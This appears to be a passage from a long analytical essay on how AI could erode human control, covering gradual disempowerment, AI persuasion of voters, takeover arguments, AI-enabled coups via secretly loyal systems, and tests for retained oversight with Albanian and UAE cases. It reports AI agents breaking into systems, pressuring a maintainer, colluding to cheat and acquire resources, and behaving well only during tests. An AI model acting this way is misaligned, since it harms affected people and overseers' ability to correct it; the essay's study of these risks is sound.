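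Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rise in the company tax share towards those levels would be a useful warning, though Norway shows that such a share doesn't determine how a government treats its people.

### Pensioners, shareholders and loyal AI

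Pensioners are a good counterexample to the strike example because voting is enough to protect them. They do little paid work, so a strike by them would cost the state almost nothing, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

One reply is that pensioners live among people whom the state still needs. Workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so a government that stopped counting pensioners' votes would face strikes by everyone else. If AI did nearly all the work, the whole population would be in the position of pensioners, with no workers to strike on their behalf. The counterexample still shows that people can keep political power for decades without producing much, if elections are honest. The two sides disagree about whether governments would keep holding honest elections once strikes no longer threatened them.

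People could also live without wages if every citizen owned a share in the AI companies. Norway's fund holds $300,000 for each person, including children, and a 4% return on that is $12,000 a year. A fund that owned a large part of a much richer economy could pay far more.

But people can own something without controlling it. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points to the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. Christiano imagined investors who own ever more valuable shares but depend on advisers who only make them think they have an effect. Owners also depend on courts and police to protect their property, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could change the law. Still, many of the English landowners stayed rich for generations after losing their lead. Shared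 ownership might therefore do more to prevent absolute disempowerment than relative disempowerment, and preventing the absolute kind would matter more to many people.

A third hope is that everyone will have a loyal AI delegate as capable as the systems companies and governments use. Kulveit and colleagues list such delegates among their possible remedies. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight and explain to its owner how the bill would affect their pension. It could also keep up with decisions made too fast for people to follow.

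However, a delegate can only bargain with what its owner has, and a worker whose labour nobody wants has nothing to withhold. Loyal delegates wouldn't stop the competition between companies either. Even a perfectly loyal AI system would advise the careful company in the earlier example to drop the checks, because otherwise it would go out of business. Loyal delegates would help most where people still have votes or property, and where the problem is that they don't understand what is happening or can't organise in time.

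### Whether AI can change how people vote

If voting became people's main remaining form of control, it would matter a great deal whether AI could influence their votes. Christiano's example of Bob and Alice suggests that it might, because an AI system can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently than earlier technology did. They propose testing how well the most advanced systems write persuasive prose and sway people's emotions, and monitoring how systems already in use influence their users.

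A little persuasion can be enough to make a group fail. In the games that Møller and colleagues ran, selfish assistants lowered the average contribution by less than one token, and many groups failed as a result. A similarly small shift could change the result of a close election, although people's political opinions may be harder to change than their decisions about a few tokens.

A company that wanted to influence an election could have its chatbot argue openly for one side. It could also have the chatbot slip in arguments against a user's views whenever a related subject came up, without revealing why.

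Hidden persuasion might have less effect in any one conversation, but it could go on for years, and users who didn't notice it would have no reason to look for opposing arguments.

Open persuasion is easier to notice and answer. If both sides in an election use equally good AI, much of the effect may cancel out, but not if one side has much better systems or if the few companies that supply the assistants all want the same thing, such as weaker rules for AI. Voters are still in control when a good argument changes their minds. They would lose control if the same few organisations could reliably produce whatever majority they wanted, because voters could then no longer reverse a decision those organisations liked.

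### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual disempowerment from a sociological perspective. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, such as companies using profits to win political influence that brings them more profits. They leave out opposing feedback, in which people notice what is happening, become angry and organise. As a result, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

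Jedlička gives several historical examples of workers opposing new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union, with its strong labour protections, might cope with the disruption better than the United States, and China's government might control the technology more tightly.

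He goes further and suggests that people might expect extremely powerful AI so strongly that they force governments to restrict it before anyone builds it. He calls this a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world beyond recognition.

This makes Kulveit and colleagues sound slightly more one-sided than they are. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose regulation, taxes on AI and stronger democratic procedures. They also argue that AI would help governments predict and stop a revolt. Jedlička is right that they give resistance little room in their account of how events would unfold. But his examples are better evidence that people fight back than that they win. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that gradual disempowerment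 could go on for a long time before an uprising interrupted it.

Resistance works best while companies and governments still need the people who resist. If wages rise until shortly before they collapse, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues include, most workers would have little reason to strike during the years when a strike would be most effective. But people can act before their pay falls if they expect it to fall.

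Some people already resist AI. Jedlička lists hunger strikes against the development of advanced AI, attempts to sabotage AI systems by feeding them bad training data, and union bargaining over AI at work. He thinks these protests are too small to stop AI from spreading but could grow, particularly if they combine with other grievances such as surveillance. Public beliefs about AI matter here as much as its actual effects, since people may turn against the technology if they blame it for lay-offs that bad management caused.

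Jedlička expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to defend it against resistance, backed by the companies' money and political influence. If Olson was right about small groups with a lot at stake, these workers would organise more easily than the much larger public.

Elections would be a better test than protests because the winners can change the law. If candidates who promised to limit AI defeated candidates funded by the AI industry, that would support Jedlička, since it would show the public pushing back and the industry failing to turn its money into votes. It would be weaker evidence against the argument as a whole if companies and governments still needed nearly all the people who voted. The new government might also satisfy its voters by lowering electricity bills or protecting children from chatbots, which it could do without keeping people in charge of anything. A law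 that kept people in control of important decisions, and that survived after companies found out what it cost them, would be better evidence that voters can stop gradual disempowerment.

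## The argument that AI systems, or a few people using them, could seize power

People who lose influence gradually may have years to notice and resist, but a seizure of power might leave them only days. People often confuse two arguments that AI could make such a seizure possible. In the first, an AI takeover, AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend and seize decisive power against human wishes. In the second, an AI-enabled coup, a leader, company or faction uses obedient AI systems to take power from everyone else.

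### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step case for takeover is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021). Carlsmith set out six premises, each assuming the ones before it, and asked whether all six would come true by 2070. The central idea is that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system with a long-term goal will usually get further if it has more money and computers and nobody can switch it off. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

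He begins with the premise that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. AI already fits much of this description in software, but politics may be different. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already near the limit of what is possible at these tasks. In Møller and colleagues' games, selfish AI assistants talked players into choices that left the players poorer on average. This is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, though only a few cents were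 at stake and the games did not compare the AI with trained humans.

The next premise is that companies and governments will have strong incentives to build and use such systems. One objection is that a business needs a dependable tool more than a strategist. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred people who build AI agents. Of the agents whose independence the survey could measure, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. However, builders limit their agents' independence because the agents make mistakes, so they will probably give better agents more independence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that where a person has to approve every action, the person will often approve without checking or the company will lose to a less careful rival.

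Carlsmith then claims that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use. One reason is that testing can miss rare flaws. Suppose a flaw shows up in one situation out of ten million. A company that tests a million situations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If customers then give the system 100 million tasks a day, the flaw shows up about ten times a day.

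Narayanan and Kapoor object that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has worked well on less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before letting it run a factory. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will take instructions too literally, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well only during tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help detect it.

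According to the fourth premise, some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total, or about 1% of the world's annual output. Smaller failures would probably come first, and a government that had seen a $1 billion failure would have good reason to prevent a larger one. But developers might correct only the behaviour they had seen and leave its cause in place.

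The hardest premise to defend is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, because people would fight back with the help of other AI systems. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, one participant argued that to conquer the world, an agent would have to be close to the best at every relevant skill, which no human has ever been. Another replied that AI skills tend to improve together, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas a person usually improves in only a few areas at a time.

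Finally, Carlsmith claims that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He objects to humans losing power to systems they no longer control, though he does not assume that humans should always keep it. Someone might object that AI systems could run the world well, or that the systems' own lives could have value. But a good outcome would depend on luck, because the aims of such systems would be an accident of how developers trained them.

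Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a stronger claim in *The Problem*. They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that it is very likely to have the wrong goals, and that if anyone builds AI beyond human ability with today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Carlsmith's argument is easier to accept because it doesn't require AI to improve extremely quickly or a single system to dominate the world, but without those conditions people would also have more time and more allies to fight back.

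### Misconduct by AI agents in 2026

For years, people argued about AI takeover mostly with thought experiments. In 2026, AI agents began to do serious things that nobody had asked for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May and broke into other companies' systems in July. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of AI misconduct by mid-October.

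Also in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The test ran with some safeguards switched off, and the institute said no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

These incidents show that AI agents can break rules they appear to understand. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Newer models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

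The incidents also suggest that developers can be slow to notice or stop misconduct. In the essay *P(doom)*, software developer Ronacher (2026) complains that OpenAI and Anthropic operate at such a scale that they can apparently be "completely blind" to what their systems are doing. OpenAI's agents misbehaved for weeks before the company gave a public account. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected misconduct to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign.

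The evidence for takeover is much weaker. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that groups of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and chose leaders. Carlsmith's argument would lead us to expect agents to acquire resources to finish a task. But the damage was nowhere near $1 trillion, and the agents did not keep control of anything important. Ronacher notes that people can turn such agents off once they find them. He considers it possible for AI to survive on its own, but doesn't think it is anywhere close to doing so. The incidents don't show whether the agents had lasting aims of their own or were just too persistent in carrying out their tasks.

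### Capability and reliability

Skorburg argues that any takeover would require AI to be far more reliable than it is. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, but the chance that it succeeds all four times is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Companies can therefore make the same model look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on which figure they report. On real tax work, the best models were correct 78% of the time on a single attempt, but were correct five times in a row in only 29% of cases. On a test of realistic office projects, the leading model met every requirement in 3% of projects.

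A takeover seems to require a long series of successes. An AI system might have to influence officials for years, or run a criminal business for months without getting caught, and a single mistake could expose it. If a plan has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 37% of the time.

But this protection could disappear quickly. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, the plan would succeed 90% of the time. A system that detects its own mistakes can also correct some of them before they matter. And some parts of a takeover might need only one success. An attacker with a 1% chance of breaking into a computer will almost certainly get in after a thousand attempts, unless the failures alert somebody.

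Skorburg agrees that the gap between capability and reliability won't last. He expects organisations to close it by rebuilding their work around AI. He fears this more than a rebellion because organisations may be unable to undo the change. His argument against the takeover scenario therefore also gives reason to take gradual disempowerment seriously.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case against the takeover argument. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge of it. They stress that capability is different from power, so an AI system can be extremely good at planning and still have little power if people limit the data, money and machines it can use. They recommend methods that engineers already know, such as audits, restricted access, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a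 safety limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt these methods partly because unsafe products fail. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Uber sold its lax self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. In other industries, such as aviation and meatpacking, regulation ended races to cut corners. They admit that this has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to prove which product caused which harm.

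They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to find out. Astronomers were in a similar position in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and better measurements could show whether it was on course to hit. Such uncertainty is a good reason to do more research, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

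AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without also getting its aims right. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI is like past technologies from the claim that its effects will arrive gradually. Their case for slow adoption has weakened since April 2025, when they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But those companies are unusually keen to adopt it, and hospitals or courts may take much longer.

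Other sceptics expect competing AI systems to check one another, because if one system tried to seize power, the owners of many others would have a strong reason to use them to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before hackers find them.

This would work best if the systems were about equally strong and didn't share the same flaws. Copies of one model might fail together or cooperate with one another. The agents that Yudkowsky and colleagues describe did cooperate, but they all came from one company, so their behavior is weak evidence of how rival companies' systems would behave. A balance of power also doesn't necessarily protect those too weak to take part in it. European empires competed fiercely with one another and still divided most of Africa among themselves.

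### Coups with obedient AI

AI could help a few people seize power even if it always did what it was told. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that nobody has ever been able to take over a country alone. A ruler needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. If AI did their jobs, a very small group might be able to seize power, even in an established democracy.

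Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each purchase might look like ordinary modernisation.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project builds systems that appear to serve their buyers but are loyal to him. If the army and police both bought them, he could turn both against the government.
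- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have much better AI than anyone else for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

Each of these routes has obstacles. Replacing an army takes years, and a parliament can insist on human crews. The misconduct of 2026 suggests that developers can't yet make AI reliably loyal, whether openly or secretly. Exclusive access helps only while rivals are behind, and a lead of a few months may be too short.

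A coup by people using AI could require less capable AI than a takeover by AI itself, so it might become possible sooner. The plotters could do the planning themselves, correct the AI's mistakes, and use it mainly for jobs that people might refuse to do. A coup could also turn into a takeover. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it. If its aims were not what they thought, it could keep the power for itself.

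AI could also make a coup less likely to be stopped by a refusal, even if each AI system is as likely to refuse as a human commander. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each is 90% likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ten copies of one AI system would probably all make the same decision, so the chance would be close to 90%. Real commanders don't decide independently either, because an officer who refuses alone may go to prison, while one who refuses along with everyone else is safe. Refusing is a collective-action problem, since each officer would prefer that others took the risk.

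### The night of 3 December 2024 in Seoul

A recent coup attempt in South Korea failed partly because people held back. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to parliament, where the opposition had a majority. The Constitutional Court's ruling, reproduced in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, describes soldiers arriving by helicopter and breaking windows to get inside. Yoon told the army to "break down the door and pull out those inside" before enough members had gathered for a vote. Some members climbed over fences to get past the police.

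Parliament voted to end martial law, which lasted six hours. The court credited citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Won writes in *Testing Democratic Resilience* (2025) that soldiers and police carried out illegal orders half-heartedly and that some actively resisted. The law alone would not have been enough, since an earlier president had ignored a similar vote in 1952. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) reported.

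The national police chief did carry out Yoon's orders, and Newsday reported that the Constitutional Court later removed him from office for it. According to GIGA, a German research institute, core military leaders were loyal to Yoon, and a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. The hesitation that saved parliament seems to have come largely from lower-ranking people, whom a president can't choose individually. Armed robots could replace many of them, and would hold back from clearing the chamber only if their designers had built them to.

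### Obedience and leverage

Making AI more obedient reduces the danger that it will seize power itself, but may increase the danger that a few people will use it to stage a coup. The natural compromise is AI that obeys lawful orders and refuses illegal ones. If every copy refused, it would be a stronger check on a coup than an army of conscripts who might be too afraid to refuse.

But someone has to decide which orders are illegal. Yoon claimed that an emergency justified martial law, and the Constitutional Court didn't rule on that claim until four months later. An AI soldier would have had to decide within minutes. If developers let it overrule its commander whenever it thought he was wrong, they would give it some of the independence that makes a takeover possible. A short list of forbidden orders, such as arresting members of parliament, would leave less to its judgment, but a plotter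 might get around the list with an order that wasn't on it.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend safeguards that depend less on the AI's own judgment. Developers would set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several independent groups. Governments would buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor observe, however, that making powerful AI widely available spreads power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

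Tools for collective action raise the same problem, because whoever controls a system that others need in order to cooperate has leverage over all of them. In the ten-country treaty, the AI mediator has each country's limit: the coal-dependent country will accept any deal worth at least 3, and each of the others will pay it up to 0.5. Every government would sign a deal in which the other nine pay between about 0.22 and 0.5 each, leaving the coal country with between 3 and 5.5. A company that secretly controlled the mediator could favor either side without proposing a deal that any government would reject.

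Control of the arbitrator would be worth even more. Each country has deposited 3.5, so the arbitrator decides what happens to 35. Whoever controlled it could threaten an honest government with a false finding of cheating, and the government would be better off granting any favour that cost it less than 3.5. Human judges could hear appeals, if they understood the evidence well enough to disagree with the AI. If countries could withdraw their deposits whenever they distrusted the arbitrator, this threat would disappear, but the deposits would no longer deter cheating.

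## When handing decisions to an AI authority counts as losing control

Governments might give an AI system power over them on purpose, because an authority that no country can defy is one way to stop free-riding. The ten countries did something like this when they gave their deposits to the treaty's arbitrator. It is harder to say when a government that has bound itself has lost control.

### Hobbes's sovereign and Valencia's water court

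Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for such an authority in *Leviathan* (1651), just after the English Civil War. Without a government, he reasoned, whoever keeps a promise first risks being cheated, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He proposed that everyone agree with everyone else to obey one sovereign, either a person or an assembly. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so subjects can't accuse it of breaking the agreement. They also have no right to replace it, though they owe it obedience only as long as it can protect them.

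John Locke argued in 1689 that it would be foolish to escape from polecats and foxes by submitting to a lion, meaning that people would not be safer from one another under an absolute ruler who could do them more harm. Hobbes's sovereign needed soldiers and tax collectors, which gave its subjects some implicit control. An AI sovereign might not need people in these roles, and its subjects would then lose that control.

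Many of the groups Ostrom studied had an authority of their own, although people often cite her work as evidence that groups can manage without a sovereign. On the irrigated farmland around Valencia in Spain, for example, the farmers on each canal elect an official, and these officials sit together as a court that can fine anyone who takes too much water. A farmer can't ignore a fine, but the farmers can together vote the official out. Ostrom's evidence therefore doesn't refute Hobbes's case for enforcement, but it does undermine his claim that subjects must give up the right to replace the enforcer.

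### A single decision-maker for the world

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. A singleton could be an AI system or a world government, and either could leave people free to live in many different ways within limits. It could end arms races and free-riding between countries because no country could defy it, but nobody could correct it if it governed badly.

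The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case for wanting something like this in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He describes situations in which competition for one thing pushes people to sacrifice everything else they value, and names this process Moloch, after the god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen such situations in the essay, including one in which fish farmers would all gain from filtering their waste but can't punish those who don't. Alexander considers strict authoritarian rule as a way out, but rejects it because such a society would probably lose to foreign competitors. He hopes instead for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to end the competition and devoted to human values.

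*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that the result would change if they were only 95% selfish. That wouldn't be enough for the ten countries. If a government gives other countries' gains 5% as much weight as its own, it values a cut at 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the cut still costs 4. The weight would have to exceed a third for the cut to be worthwhile. A little goodwill might matter much more in a small group whose members know one another and can shame a free-rider.

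The economist Robin Hanson raises a more serious problem in *Earth a Status Report*. Organisations tend to decay as they age, and he thinks only competition at the largest scale has reliably cured this so far. Companies go bankrupt and empires fall, and better-run ones replace them. A world government would have no rival to replace it. A Gardener would therefore have to share human values from the start and keep them indefinitely, without competition or voters to correct it.

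### An AI climate regulator in four versions

Most proposals for AI authority would give the AI much less power than a singleton would have. Suppose the ten countries have all agreed to appoint an AI climate regulator and have to decide how much power to give it.

| Version | Does free-riding stop? | Who can change course? |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | No, because a country still gets 9 for dropping out and 6 for staying | Each government |
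| Default-setter | Only if overruling the AI costs a government more than 3 | Each government, if it accepts that cost |
| Binding but repealable | Yes, if the fine is more than 3 | Seven governments together |
| Irrevocable | Yes | Nobody |

As an adviser, the regulator recommends a cut for each country and publishes its reasons. These countries already know what they should do, so its advice changes nothing.

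As a default-setter, the AI authority sends each country's plan straight to the power companies, which follow it unless their government objects. A government that objects has to explain itself to voters and to the other nine countries. If it counts that embarrassment as a loss of 1, dropping out leaves it with 8, so it drops out. If it counts the embarrassment as a loss of 3.5, dropping out leaves it with only 5.5, so it stays. Defaults can be powerful. For example, far more workers save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically. But a finance ministry with $3 billion at stake will look more closely at the default than a new employee filling in forms.

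In the third version, the regulator takes 3.5 from the deposit of any country that fails to cut, and no country can exempt itself. Any seven of the ten can vote to change the regulator's rules or abolish it. The fine is large enough to make every country comply, and none has a reason to vote for abolition, because that would end the cuts for everyone. But if a war made clean equipment scarce and raised the cost of a cut to 12, full cooperation would leave each country with 10 − 12 = −2, and all ten would vote to suspend the cuts.

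The number of votes needed to change the treaty matters. If repeal had to be unanimous, a coal-dependent country that received payments from the others could keep every country in the treaty after it had stopped being useful. If six of the ten votes were enough to change any rule, six countries could make the other four pay for everything.

With an irrevocable regulator, the countries would keep losing 2 a year for as long as the same crisis lasted. They might still be tempted to create one, because investors value a promise more when nobody can cancel it. If a low-carbon steelworks takes twenty years to pay for itself and there is a 5% chance each year that governments repeal the treaty, the chance that the treaty lasts long enough is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

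An irrevocable climate regulator would also be hard to confine to climate. Ten governments that wanted to be rid of it could cut off its electricity or send soldiers to its data centres. To survive, it would need the ability to stop them, which is the first of the powers in Bostrom's definition and goes beyond regulating the climate.

People keep control only if they can still leave an arrangement, but a commitment works because leaving is hard. The third version eases this conflict by making it hard for one party to leave alone but possible for all of them to leave together. Some conflict remains, because every change that makes leaving together easier also makes the commitment less dependable.

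### Central banks, constitutional courts and the ozone treaty

People already live with authorities of the third kind. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates and let prices rise afterwards. If businesses expect this, they raise prices in advance, so many countries have let an independent central bank set interest rates. In Britain, the government still chooses the inflation target, and a 1998 law lets the Treasury give the Bank of England orders in extreme economic circumstances. Parliament has to approve such an order within 28 days, so the government can take back control only in public and with a reason it is willing to defend.

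Constitutional courts bind governments more tightly. In Germany, changing the constitution takes two-thirds of both chambers of parliament, and no majority can remove a few principles, such as democracy and human dignity. These protections are close to irrevocable, but they preserve people's ability to govern themselves rather than taking a decision away from them. Germany's constitutional court also depends on officials and police to carry out its rulings.

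The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for the climate regulator. Its members restrict trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stay out, and rich members help poor ones pay for substitutes. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor countries can tighten the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new timetable binds all members. A country may leave with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years. Every country has joined and none has left. Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes soon became affordable.

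These authorities are all made up of people who retire, explain themselves to colleagues and need others to carry out their decisions. This gives the rest of society some control over them that no treaty or constitution had to create. If an AI system did the same job, its designers would have to build in that control deliberately.

### Four tests of retained control

The comparison suggests four questions to ask about any AI system with power over people:

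1. Can the people it binds change its instructions or abolish it, by a procedure they could realistically complete?
2. Do enough people understand its decisions to notice a bad one?
3. Does it need people to carry out its decisions, and could they refuse?
4. If it were switched off, could people do its job again before serious harm occurred?

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher examined what he calls algocracy, government in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's part in them. If algorithms make better decisions than people, officials have a good reason to defer to them. But citizens are then subject to decisions they can't follow or take part in, and Danaher thinks this makes the decisions less legitimate even when they are good. He considered resisting such systems and adapting to them, for example by having experts review the algorithms,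 but doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

Expert review seems more promising. Most citizens can't check a central bank's models either, so they rely on outside economists who can, and who disagree with the bank in public. An AI regulator could pass the second test in the same way if several independent groups could access its data and reproduce its reasoning. It would fail if the only experts who understood it worked for the company that built it.

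The fourth test is the easiest to overlook. Seven governments may have the right to abolish the regulator, but they won't if it runs their power grids and the last engineers who knew how to run them without it have retired. The third version has then become the fourth without anyone deciding that it should. Governments could guard against this by running part of the grid without AI for a few weeks each year, which would cost money but keep engineers in practice.

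Passing all four tests doesn't guarantee good decisions. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt used a simple program to check whether people had received too much welfare. The program spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly calculated that many people with irregular work had claimed too much. The government demanded money from more than 400,000 people. Critics understood the error early, and officials could have refused to send the letters. Ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time, but did so only after a legal challenge. The people harmed by the scheme had little control over it.

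### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his cabinet and promised it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella began as a chatbot on a government website. A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister", and the constitution requires ministers to be human.

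Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decree, and the Constitutional Court rejected their request in October 2026 because Rama's AI minister is not legally a minister. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) explains that the court ruled this way partly because the decree created no new ministry. But the court also held that using a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

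Diella's role in tenders is still mostly a plan. In a speech included in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Prime Minister Rama said the government was ready to start building a new procurement system. Diella would gather information on each bidder from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives next autumn as the target for bringing AI into procurement. The government says people will still make the decisions, but according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama*, the prime minister is aiming for a process run entirely through AI.

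For now, Albania easily passes three of the tests: its government can drop Diella at any time, officials still award the contracts, and they still know how to do it. It does less well on understanding, because when DW looked into Diella, the government had given no details of its training data, its code or the people supervising it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that officials had yet to explain fully how Diella would oversee tenders.

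The same article also reports that prosecutors accuse the heads of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The investigation is continuing, and Diella's own development was not one of the tenders in question. Still, an AI system's owners can take bribes even if the system can't. If Diella did evaluate bids, a corrupt official could change the scoring rules once instead of influencing each tender.

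### AI-drafted laws in the United Arab Emirates

The government of the United Arab Emirates is building an AI system to help write laws and wants to make it available in 2027. According to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the system will connect laws with court rulings, public services and public opinion, look for gaps, and propose drafts for specialists to review. It will also track how laws are enforced and what effects they have. The government hopes to pass laws up to 70% faster and aims to move half of its work to AI agents within two years.

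In December 2026, the UAE cabinet issued a decree-law that limits how federal bodies can hand decisions to AI. According to TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities*, these bodies may use AI to make decisions, but not to exercise their discretionary powers, which call for an official's judgment. In such cases, AI may only analyse and recommend. Al Amir, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, adds that officials must tell people when AI played a substantive role in a decision that affects them legally, and that people keep their existing rights to appeal.

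On paper, the AI advises on difficult decisions and does something closer to setting the default for routine ones, such as issuing a trade licence to anyone who meets the conditions. Human oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, and the cabinet will write the detailed rules. Much therefore depends on how carefully people check the AI's output.

The 70% target makes careful checking harder. If a law now takes 100 days and specialists spend 40 of them reading and arguing about it, a 30-day process leaves them less time than they need, even if the AI writes the draft instantly. They could still refuse a bad draft, but they would be less likely to spot one. If young lawyers stop learning to draft laws because AI does it, the country may eventually fail the fourth test as well.

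The UAE also complicates the first test. Its rulers can cancel the system whenever they want, but its citizens can't, because the national assembly is advisory and only partly elected. Citizens had little explicit control over legislation before AI. For them, the greater risk may be to implicit control, since a state that moves half its work to AI agents needs fewer officials who might object.

### Developers' commitments to human oversight

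Some AI companies say that their models should not resist human control. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says its Claude models should generally put safety first when their aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during this phase of AI development. Its reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without anyone knowing. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that might become irrevocable.

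Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that models would have to accept being shut down and would have to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

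These commitments are mostly relevant to the first test. A model that accepts correction is easier to repeal than one that resists, but this depends on the training working, and the misconduct by AI agents in 2026 is a reason to doubt that it does. The commitments can't ensure that people understand the model's decisions or could do its job themselves.

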